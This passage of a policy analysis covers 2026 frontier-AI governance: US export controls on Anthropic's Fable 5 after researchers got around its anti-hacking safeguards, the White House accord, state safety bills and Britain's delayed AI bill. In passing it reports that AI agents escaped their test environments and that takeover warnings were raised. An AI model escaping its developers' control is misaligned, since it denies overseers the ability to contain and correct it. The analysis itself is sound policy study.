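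Section 3(c) is also narrower than some summaries suggest. It stops officials from citing section 3 as authority for a licensing scheme, but not from requiring a licence under another law. Section 5 preserves agencies' existing legal powers, including the Commerce Department's power to control exports, which the department used ten days later.

### The export controls on Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and their report reached the government.

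Capacity reports that officials first tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. On the evening of 12 June, the company received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. It barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence, even inside the United States, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), based on a copy that Bloomberg saw, adds that Lutnick did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

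The ban covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains the letter's two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department tell a company privately that it needs a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of use by military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia.

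The department had to stretch both grounds. It had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although it had concluded in published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not one. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought it had none. The letter also covered foreigners of every nationality, although the regulation concerns particular countries. Mayer Brown accepts, however, that Mythos 5's reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services.

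An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. The controls ended within three weeks, so the courts probably had little time to rule on them.

Anthropic thought the danger was small. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that officials had described the problem only verbally, and said that other public models could find the same flaws. Anthropic later tested this, and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tried, including some much weaker ones, could produce the single working attack in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, the letter removed a widely used model without removing the ability that worried the government.

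On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a group of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, and on 30 June he lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 became available to the public again on 1 July, after 19 days. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also rejected harmless coding requests more often.

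Lutnick attached conditions to the lifting of controls on Anthropic's models. In a letter that Reuters saw, he wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on procedures for future models. He could bring back the controls if Anthropic did not do these things, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

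### Why critics called it licensing

Lutnick's letter formally required a licence only for access by foreigners, but in practice Anthropic could not offer Fable 5 to anyone until the department agreed. Anthropic got that agreement partly by making promises about models it had not yet built.

Lawmakers who disagree about how much regulation AI needs shared concerns about the action. Obernolte and Lieu, who had disagreed over GAAIA two weeks earlier, signed a letter to Lutnick on 18 June with Sam Liccardo, a Democrat, and Scott Franklin, a Republican. In the letter, published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), they described the action as a licence requirement for publicly distributing a frontier model. They asked what evidence the department had used, whether it had followed the public notice procedure in the 2018 act, and what a developer had to do to get a licence.

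Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set by statute. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) argues that, without broader safety rules, the department may have no tool other than private letters to individual companies. Before the May signing collapsed, Ball had warned that the alternative to a settled process was an "opaque and essentially lawless" one. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute worried that officials could use their role in choosing trusted partners under the June order against companies in conflict with the administration.

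Earlier in 2026 the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026) describes the return of Mythos 5 as part of a thaw in a "bitter four-month standoff". No document shows that the dispute caused the export controls. But the department did not publish its criteria, so outsiders could not check whether it would have treated a friendlier company the same way.

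OpenAI's next actions are better evidence of a licensing system than one letter to one company, which does not amount to such a system. At the government's request, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners and delayed the public launch, though it had received no public order. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the process was not "quite" optimal. After seeing Fable 5 withdrawn, a developer could reasonably conclude that it was not entirely free to refuse a request from the Commerce Department.

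### From the August framework to the trade commission

*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (CBS News, 2026) reports that officials finished the voluntary testing framework in August. They kept both its text and the benchmark for choosing models from the public. By then the problem was no longer limited to hacking by people, because several AI agents had escaped their test environments during the summer. In September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower development.

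Trump responded on 29 September with a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), they promised "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by company boards. Trump called the accord morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court. *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) notes that the text leaves open the possibility of turning its measures into laws or regulations. Sacks presented the accord as companies accepting responsibility, while Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it "a start".

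That morning Trump had promised not to limit AI development or support calls for guardrails. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reports that he vowed never to stifle a technology he expects to be "bigger than the industrial revolution". Later that day he ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" wherever the law allowed.

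The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has been tougher on the companies. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations, as part of an inquiry it began that summer. The agency wanted documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

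The commission is relying on its general power to stop unfair or deceptive business practices. If a developer told customers that outsiders tested every model and then skipped the tests, the commission could treat that as deception. This power can hold companies to what they say about safety, including in the September accord, but mostly after the fact, and it does not clearly oblige a developer to make any promise. An inquiry can still change behaviour, and Anthropic has warned that this one could impose significant costs and change how it designs models.

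In December 2025, Trump signed an order directing the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission to explain when the federal ban on deception overrides state laws that make AI models alter truthful answers. The administration thus wanted to use consumer protection law to shield developers from states, but within a year the commission was using the same law to investigate two developers. The commission is formally separate from the White House, so its inquiry is weaker evidence of Trump's priorities than the order he signed.

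### Whether the administration changed its view

The administration may have come to see frontier AI as dangerous in 2026. It first issued recommendations that ignored the subject, then withdrew a leading American product from the market, a step no government hostile to all regulation would take lightly. On the day the Fable 5 controls ended, CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons.

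The other reading is that the administration kept its aims and made an exception for hacking. The June order opens with the same criticism of "overly burdensome regulation" as earlier ones, and most of it directs agencies to protect their own computers. A model counts as a "covered frontier model" only because of its hacking abilities. The order's only provision on wrongdoing directs prosecutors to pursue people who use AI to break into computers, not the companies that build the AI. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order as a way to strengthen cybersecurity while keeping America's lead.

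The events of September help distinguish between these readings. If the White House had become worried about frontier AI in general, it should have responded more strongly to agents escaping their developers' control than it did to Mythos. The companies' leaders were also asking for a slowdown, which removed much of the usual political risk of acting. Instead, Trump offered a voluntary accord and dismissed warnings of an AI takeover as a hoax. In late November, coverage of the new House safety caucus still described the White House as opposed to regulation.

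The second reading therefore fits Trump better, though it fits some of his officials less well. Bessent reportedly wanted the May order signed, and Lutnick, who had been sceptical of AI safety concerns, signed the strictest action any American official has taken against a frontier model. The exception for hacking is also broader in practice than on paper, because banning access to a model restricts all its abilities, not just hacking.

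This suggests that Trump is more likely to sign a bill on cyber defence or incident reporting than one on loss of control, even if both put similar duties on developers. The Fable 5 case may also have given the White House a new reason to resist the FRONTIER Act, which would end the use of export controls against catastrophic risk. An administration that can already get what it wants with a private letter may not want to give up that power.

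## Case histories from the US states

Frontier safety bills have only failed in Congress, but in the states some have failed and others have passed. Researchers can therefore compare a failed bill with a similar one that passed and look for what changed between them.

California's SB 1047 and SB 53 are the best pair of bills to compare. Senator Scott Wiener wrote both, and a Democratic legislature passed both. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later. Factors that stayed the same over that year, such as the governor's party, cannot by themselves explain the different results. But the text of the bill, the president and the companies' positions all changed, and one pair of bills is not enough to show how much each change mattered.

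### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest and most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. They would have needed a way to turn off any model they directly controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Michigan Public (2024) reports that companies would also have been liable for harms their models caused. The bill would have put some duties on firms that supplied computing power for training, and created a state Board of Frontier Models to oversee the rules.

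Most of SB 53's duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must publish a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and report serious incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk. The law also protects whistleblowers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of these rules, but the law creates no liability for harm a model causes. It also imposes no shutdown duty and sets up no new board. A developer that honestly discloses a serious risk can still release the model.

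Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Anthropic endorsed SB 53. City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that SB 53 became law only after significant changes that AI developers had asked for.

The California legislature had passed SB 1047 by wide margins. The Senate vote was 32 to 1, according to California Compute, and the Assembly vote was 41 to 9, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*.

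### Why Newsom vetoed one bill and signed the other

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected to the bill's threshold, which depended on training cost and compute. He argued that smaller models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that the bill ignored how people used a model and so applied strict rules to even the most basic functions. He wanted regulation to follow an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, but he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

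SB 53 is a good test of these reasons. It also has a compute threshold, of 10²⁶ operations, and ignores whether a model is used for high-stakes or trivial tasks. The complaint about small models applies to it even more strongly, because its revenue test exempts smaller companies from most duties. If these objections had decided the matter in 2024, Newsom should have vetoed SB 53 as well. The best defence of his consistency is that a crude threshold does less damage when the duties are light, which would mean his real objection was to the duties.

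Industry opposition explains more of the veto. Shortly before it, Newsom told a Salesforce conference that SB 1047 would "have a chilling effect on the industry", according to TheWrap's *Newsom Vetoes Artificial Intelligence 'Safety' Bill*. Near the start of his veto message, he noted that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. But a governor can worry about the state's economy without being lobbied, and no published document ties the veto to a particular request. Newsom was willing to regulate AI in other ways. He signed 17 other AI bills that September, by California Compute's count, including strict rules on election deepfakes, though most of those bills placed little burden on frontier developers.

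The evidence that Newsom acted out of national ambition is much weaker. Commentators have long expected him to run for president, but presidential ambition could explain either a veto, which might please donors in the technology industry, or a signature, which would let him claim leadership on safety. His office claimed that leadership in 2025 when it called SB 53 "a model for the nation to follow" (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025).

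Federal policy had also changed. In 2024 Newsom cited the safety work of a federal institute and wrote that a California-only approach might be warranted, "especially absent federal action by Congress". By September 2025 Trump had revoked Biden's AI order and Congress had still not passed a frontier AI law. The governor's office then defended SB 53 as filling the gap. But federal inaction was at least as good an argument for a bill as strong as SB 1047, and Newsom did not ask for one. SB 53's lighter duties and the weaker industry opposition therefore probably mattered most. Comparing the two bills cannot show which of these mattered more, since companies objected less partly because SB 53 required less of them.

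### The expert group between the two bills

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that a group of researchers would advise the state on new rules. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's supreme court. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047 and ran an AI start-up that had raised $230 million, according to Fortune (2024).

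The group's 2025 report provided the evidence Newsom had demanded and gave Wiener a good idea of what the governor would accept. At the signing, Wiener thanked Newsom for "working with us to refine the legislation", which suggests that much of the bargaining over SB 53 took place before the bill reached the governor's desk. The group's three leaders wrote that the law moved California towards the "trust but verify" principles in their report.

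SB 53 relies more on trusting developers than on verifying what they do. The report recommended outside audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), but the law does not require any. Lawmakers mostly adopted the recommendations that developers minded least. The group behind the report made it easier for Newsom to sign a bill from the same author without appearing to reverse himself. It is harder to tell whether the group changed his mind, because he chose its leaders.

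### New York's RAISE Act

After the veto, Tatiana Rice of the Future of Privacy Forum predicted that other states would copy SB 1047 or try something similar (Associated Press, *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures*). New York did so in 2025 with the RAISE Act, sponsored by two Democrats, Assembly Member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes.

The act allows a closer comparison than California's bills because the governor and legislature bargained over a single bill within a few weeks. The differences between the text that passed in June 2025 and the text Governor Kathy Hochul accepted in December show fairly directly what legislators conceded to get her signature. An earlier draft shows what they had already given up before the bill passed.

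| Provision | Early draft | Passed in June 2025 | Agreed in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Banned | Banned | No ban |
| Annual outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Special whistleblower protection | Yes | No | No |
| Which developers have the main duties | Over $100 million spent on training compute | Over $100 million spent on training compute | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
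| Smaller models trained to copy a frontier model | Covered | Covered if the compute cost over $5 million | No special rule |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are at risk |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Some accounts attribute to the governor cuts that legislators had already made. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) lists the audits and whistleblower protection among the provisions that her amendments removed, but neither is in the bill that legislators passed, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025). MultiState reports that Bores said state labour law covered most of what the whistleblower section would have done.

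Hochul made her changes through a "chapter amendment", a New York custom in which the governor signs a bill as passed and legislators promise in return to pass another bill soon that changes it. No law requires them to keep the promise, but according to MultiState no legislature has yet broken one. Hochul has used chapter amendments on about one bill in seven, more than any governor before her.

Governor Kathy Hochul first proposed replacing the entire text of the RAISE Act with SB 53, almost word for word. Lapowsky, in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, quotes a source who described the message as "Take it or leave it." Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) also reported the near-verbatim rewrite.

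The sponsors won some concessions. City & State New York reports that they restored the 72-hour deadline, which Hochul's proposal had extended to 15 days, and required developers to describe their safety measures in detail. They also secured a new office in the Department of Financial Services with power to write further rules. Hochul had reportedly preferred a flat maximum fine of $1 million, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), but repeat violations can now cost $3 million. Bores said the result proved that SB 53 was "merely a first step".

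The amendment weakened the bill in some ways that are easy to miss. Under the bill that passed in June, a developer would have had to report the theft of a model's weights if the theft showed an increased risk of critical harm. Under the amendment text from the New York State Legislature, a developer must report a theft only if it results in death or injury. The passed bill also let the attorney general ask a court to order a developer to stop a violation, but the new section on penalties omits this power. The amendment also moved the date the act takes effect to 1 January 2027. Under the passed bill, it would have taken effect 90 days after becoming law, in March 2026.

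The amendment did add a few duties. Large developers must send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. To operate a frontier model in New York, they must also file a statement of their ownership and contacts and pay a fee towards the new office. This is a form of registration, but it does not depend on whether a model is safe.

Hochul's stated reason was that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to her signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Phrases such as "unreasonable risk" and "appropriate safeguards" were indeed vague and would have left a lot to the courts. But cutting fines tenfold and replacing a test of training costs with one of revenue did not make the duties any more specific.

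In *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, Andrews attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry. The American Prospect points to fundraisers that technology interests had held for Hochul in the preceding weeks. One of Lapowsky's anonymous sources had a "gut reaction" that Hochul had been scared by an industry super PAC, which had just run an advertisement attacking Bores. Her spokesperson replied that donations do not affect her decisions. Bores had also recently held a fundraiser that brought her $250,000.

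The same article reports that Tech:NYC, the city's technology trade group, had told legislators it preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to SB 53's, and that Hochul's proposal ignored those preferences. This complicates the simplest explanation, that she gave the industry what it lobbied for. She may have been listening to other companies, or she may have wanted New York's law to match California's just as Trump was attacking states for creating a patchwork of laws. The public evidence does not show which.

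### Why Illinois could require audits

Illinois's SB 315 includes the annual audits that New York legislators had dropped. Otherwise it mostly follows the California and New York laws, with New York's reporting deadlines and maximum fines. The House passed it 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to Capitol News Illinois, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026. Most of the law takes effect in January 2027, and the audits start a year later.

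Illinois's audits are less demanding than the ones in New York's early draft. That draft would have required auditors to check compliance with a whole section of the act, including the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, so they would have had to judge whether a model was too dangerous. An Illinois auditor checks whether a developer follows its own safety framework. Scott Wisor of the safety group Secure AI, who helped shape the Illinois bill, said a company could pass its audit and still release something risky (Dougherty 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

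OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, whereas Google, Meta and OpenAI had not supported SB 1047. By 2026 the developers already had to follow most of these rules in California and soon would in New York, so a third law added little work apart from the audits. OpenAI also had a strategic reason, because it wanted a single standard and matching state laws were the closest alternative to a federal one. Its vice president of global policy, Ann O'Leary, said in *Behind the scenes of Illinois’ AI regulatory negotiations* (Moore 2026) that the laws in California, New York and Illinois were helping to create "a de facto nationwide approach".

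OpenAI's support for state safety rules had limits. It had earlier backed an Illinois bill that would have let AI developers escape liability for catastrophic harm. WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill* reports that the company later called its blanket support an oversight and said it had never favoured the liability shield.

Other technology groups fought the audits. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, argued that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress also opposed the bill, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work*. Daniel Didech, the bill's Democratic House sponsor, kept the audit requirement after legislative researchers found enough firms able to do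 the work. Amendments then clarified who could conduct audits and what they should cover, and protected companies' confidential information.

Sponsors had already given up a stricter proposal. Didech's earlier bill, which Anthropic supported, would have made large developers write child-protection plans for chatbots and report incidents involving children. Mary Edly-Allen, the Senate sponsor, had introduced a matching bill but switched to SB 315 after negotiations identified what she called "recommendations and red lines". This process removed other duties but kept the audits, and the near-unanimous votes followed.

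Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April, while legislators were holding hearings, may also have helped SB 315 pass, and Didech mentioned the model at the signing. Having few frontier developers to lose may have helped Illinois too, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because New York also has few and Hochul still demanded a rewrite. The companies' support is a more convincing difference between the two states, though a single successful bill is not enough to establish whether SB 315 would have failed without it.

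### White House pressure in Utah and Florida

In Utah, Doug Fiefia's HB 286 required less of developers than SB 315. Frontier developers would have had to publish safety and child-protection plans, report serious incidents and respect whistleblower protections. A supportive Washington Examiner opinion article, *Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation* (2026), pointed out that the bill created no new agency and gave individuals no right to sue. A committee had approved the bill unanimously, according to PYMNTS.

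On 12 February 2026 the White House sent Utah's Republican Senate majority leader a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), which called the measure "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda" and gave no further reason. Michael McKell, the bill's Senate sponsor, told KUER (2026) that the White House had raised national security concerns, but he did not explain them when asked. Days after the memo, House majority leader Casey Snider moved to "circle" the bill, which sets it aside (Utah Public Radio, 2026), and it never got a final vote.

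This is strong evidence for a case history. The memo is public, the bill was advancing until the memo arrived, and Fiefia said in NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026) that the intervention had stopped the vote. Snider's reasons remain unclear, so he may have had other objections. But Republican legislators evidently saw the White House as the problem. Mintz's *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) reports that more than 50 of them, from 22 states, wrote to Trump on 3 March asking him to ease the pressure. They pointed out that his December order had exempted child safety.

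Florida's SB 482, which Governor Ron DeSantis promoted as an "AI Bill of Rights", was further from frontier policy. It was mainly about chatbots and would have let parents control how their children used them. The Senate passed it 35 to 2 (WUSF, 2026), but the Republican House speaker, Daniel Perez, refused to bring it to a vote and said AI was a matter for the federal government. According to Around Osceola's *DeSantis, state House of Representatives differ on AI legislation*, the House had sent its version to four committees, usually a sign that leaders oppose a bill.

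DeSantis tried again in an April special session. The Senate approved the measure a second time, and the House again declined to take it up. The White House had contacted Perez and his staff about opposing the proposal, according to The Daily Signal's *Florida Speaker Kills DeSantis AI Safeguards Bill*. Perez might well have blocked it anyway. *Florida’s ‘AI Bill of Rights’* (Caputo, 2026) describes Perez's House as staunchly opposed to most of DeSantis's ideas. Federal pressure probably gave Perez a respectable reason for a decision that also suited him in his dispute with the governor.

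### Governors, legislatures and legislative leaders

| Bill | Main duties | Legislative votes | Governor's action | Changes made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047, 2024 | Safeguards, ability to shut models down, liability for harm | Senate 32–1, Assembly 41–9 | Vetoed | None after passage |
| California SB 53, 2025 | Safety framework, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Passed both chambers | Signed | Negotiated with the governor before passage |
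| New York RAISE Act, 2025 | Safety plan, incident reports, ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models | Senate 58–1, passed the Assembly | Signed in return for a rewrite | Ban removed, fines cut by 90%, revenue test added |
| Illinois SB 315, 2026 | Safety framework, incident reports, annual audits | House 110–0, Senate 52–5 | Signed | Audits delayed to 2028 before passage |
| Utah HB 286, 2026 | Safety and child-protection plans, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Unanimous in committee, no final vote | Never reached him | None that satisfied the White House |
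| Florida SB 482, 2026 | Parental control of children's chatbot use | Senate 35–2, no House vote | Supported it, but it never reached him | None that satisfied the House speaker |

In California and New York, the governor was a bigger obstacle to strict AI bills than the floor vote. Legislators passed such bills by wide margins (PRIA is the source for New York's Senate vote), but the governors vetoed one and removed most of the force from the other. Governors have reasons to be more cautious than legislators, since they answer for the whole state's economy and a company threatening to leave can direct its complaint at one person.

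Lopsided votes can also exaggerate how much legislators wanted a bill, because voting for a strict measure is easy when the governor will probably soften it. Overriding Newsom's veto of SB 1047 would have required two-thirds of each chamber. That meant 54 votes in the Assembly, where Engadget counted 41 for the bill. New York's Senate had far more than the two-thirds it needed for an override, but the sponsors accepted a rewrite instead of finding out whether those senators would vote to override Hochul.

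The table also leaves out most of what legislatures block. New York's audit provisions and Illinois's child-protection duties were dropped before the final votes. A governor's likely objections can also shape a bill at that stage, as they did with SB 53, so it is often impossible to tell which branch was responsible for removing a provision.

Legislative leaders stopped both the Utah and Florida bills without a recorded vote in the full House, and in Florida they did so against the governor's wishes. In Utah, a single sentence from the White House to a party leader appears to have been enough to stop the bill. For a White House that wants to block state laws, persuading legislative leaders is much easier than going to court.

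## Case histories from Britain, the European Union and Canada

The number of veto points can't fully explain why restrictions on frontier AI fail. In the United States, a bill can be stopped in committee, on the Senate floor or by a presidential veto. A British prime minister with a large majority faces none of these obstacles, yet Britain has no law on frontier AI either. The European Union has had one since 2024, even though 27 governments and an elected parliament have to agree on its laws.

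### Britain's promise, 2024 to June 2026

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The party won 411 of the 650 seats in the House of Commons that July. Less than two weeks later, the King's Speech, which sets out the government's planned bills, committed the government only to "seek to establish" suitable legislation. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) noted that the accompanying briefing did not explain what the legislation might cover.

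The bill was expected to make companies hand over their models to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing. It was due soon after the election, but by early 2025 it had been delayed until at least that summer. Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months* attributes the repeated delays to fear of a backlash from the new Trump administration. A senior Labour source told The Guardian that there were still no firm proposals. Another source said a bill had been ready before Christmas, but ministers worried it would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. City AM's *UK government aligns with US with AI regulation delays* adds that they were especially worried about investment from American technology firms.

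All of these sources were anonymous, and they disagreed about whether a bill existed. In public, ministers still promised one. Lord Vallance, the science minister, said in summer 2025 that the government remained committed to AI legislation, according to PoliticsHome. According to press reports that June, ministers now wanted a broader bill that also covered copyright. That made the bill harder to write, because AI and copyright had just caused a long dispute between the Commons and the Lords over a separate data bill. In December, LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), an opinion article by a supporter of a ban on superintelligence, blamed "competing priorities" for the missing bill.

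By February 2026 the government was questioning the need for general rules on developers. *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026) is a transcript of evidence that Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, gave to the Joint Committee on Human Rights. He preferred to regulate specific harms, mostly after a product's release, and compared AI to the internet rather than to medicines, which need approval before sale. When a member asked which regulators could block a dangerous system before anyone used it, the main example he could think of was a set of conditions on automated decisions. He also welcomed a shift in international discussions from "super long-term risk" to harms people were already experiencing.

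The 2026 King's Speech did not mention an AI bill. Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament, shows that members of the House of Lords from several parties complained about this on 4 June. Lord Watson, a Labour peer, asked why the promise had been "dropped in favour of a weaker approach". Baroness Alexander, also Labour, thought the reason was that America feared falling behind China, while Britain feared slowing growth and pointed to Europe as a warning. She also said, incorrectly, that the United States had just made testing before release compulsory; testing was voluntary under Trump's order of two days earlier.

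### The committees' demands and the Manchester Compact

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, the same summer that AI agents began escaping from their test environments. On 14 September, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the Joint Committee on Human Rights, called for a dedicated AI bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. The committee was mainly concerned with discrimination, privacy and redress, so its bill would have been much broader than Labour's promise about frontier developers.

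Nine days later Narayan (2026) told Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". But at the Labour conference soon afterwards he said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build superintelligence, and that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there.

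*UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes the lawyer John Buyers, who thought Narayan was overstating the law. Copyright owners could sue a developer that trains on unlicensed material, but the developer probably wouldn't be prosecuted. The photo agency Getty Images had to drop its claim against Stability AI over training because there was no evidence that the training took place in Britain. A larger gap in Narayan's argument is that a company can train a model abroad and sell it in Britain, so the difficulty of training one at home does little to protect the British people and public bodies that use it.

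Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made a more direct demand on 18 November. *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in Britain's safeguards, including the lack of any power to halt a model's release. The AI Security Institute can test models only if companies cooperate. The committee wanted a bill in the next parliamentary session and a separate regulator that could pause risky training, block a release or suspend a service, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. Those powers would be stronger than almost any that the US Congress is considering. Labour MPs held seven of the committee's 11 seats, so the demand came largely from the government's own party.

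Two days later the government replied to the human rights committee. It did not commit to a bill, a regulator or a basis in law for the AI Security Institute, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*.

Burnham's tone changed sharply on 30 November. He had just received a letter from the AI Security Institute warning that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. A cyberattack, apparently carried out with AI tools, had also disrupted the Department for Work and Pensions. He told a committee of senior MPs that he would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI and use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to negotiate a "Manchester Compact".

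The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out the compact's four aims:

- People should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in.
- Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks.
- AI should serve good purposes, such as medicine, and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

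The second and third resemble duties in the FRONTIER Act, but the compact is so far only a proposal and binds no company. When asked about a British AI bill, Burnham indicated that international principles should come first. There is no timetable for a bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

### Why a large majority was not enough

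Ministers never introduced the British bill, so no vote, court or upper house had a chance to stop it. Other MPs can introduce their own bills, but these rarely become law. Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who chairs the human rights committee, introduced one in 2026 to ban superintelligence. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* described his bill as unlikely to get far without government support.

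Ministers' reasons for not legislating kept changing. At first they reportedly feared an American backlash, then they wanted a broader bill. Later they argued that it was better to regulate specific harms, that existing law already prevented superintelligence, and finally that international principles should come first. Some of these reasons may have been sincere, but none looks decisive on its own.

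Fear of antagonizing Washington best explains the delay in early 2025. It is a less convincing explanation for the months before Trump took office, when the bill was already late, or for the summer of 2026, when Trump's own officials had just forced Anthropic to withdraw a model. Concern about economic growth lasted longer. The human rights committee concluded that the government had focused on AI's benefits for growth, though it credited ministers with some steps on national security. Chueri and Törnberg's study of parliamentary speeches also suggests that a party in office would have this focus.

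AI safety was also a low priority for the people who could have advanced the bill. Burnham admitted that he "had to be persuaded" to put an AI minister in the Cabinet, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. The Financial Times, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, described AI as a "largely peripheral" issue for him when he took office. A minister with a full programme can drop a bill like this with little political damage, since there is no recorded vote to explain.

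Burnham's decision to put international principles first creates a new obstacle. The G20 works by consensus, and Trump has dismissed the idea of international guardrails. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that he posted in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president. If Britain waits for the G20 to agree, Trump can hold up a British bill as effectively as an American one. Waiting would also use up most of the time left in this Parliament. The summit is in November 2027, so a later bill could hardly start before 2028, and the next general election is due by August 2029.

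There is a reasonable case for Burnham's order of events, because most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, beyond the reach of British regulators, as Byrne's committee accepted. Burnham also acknowledged that governments might have to act before the summit, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The companies may now be easier to persuade. In a transcript published in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Burnham says that some people in the AI laboratories had told the government that intervention was needed.

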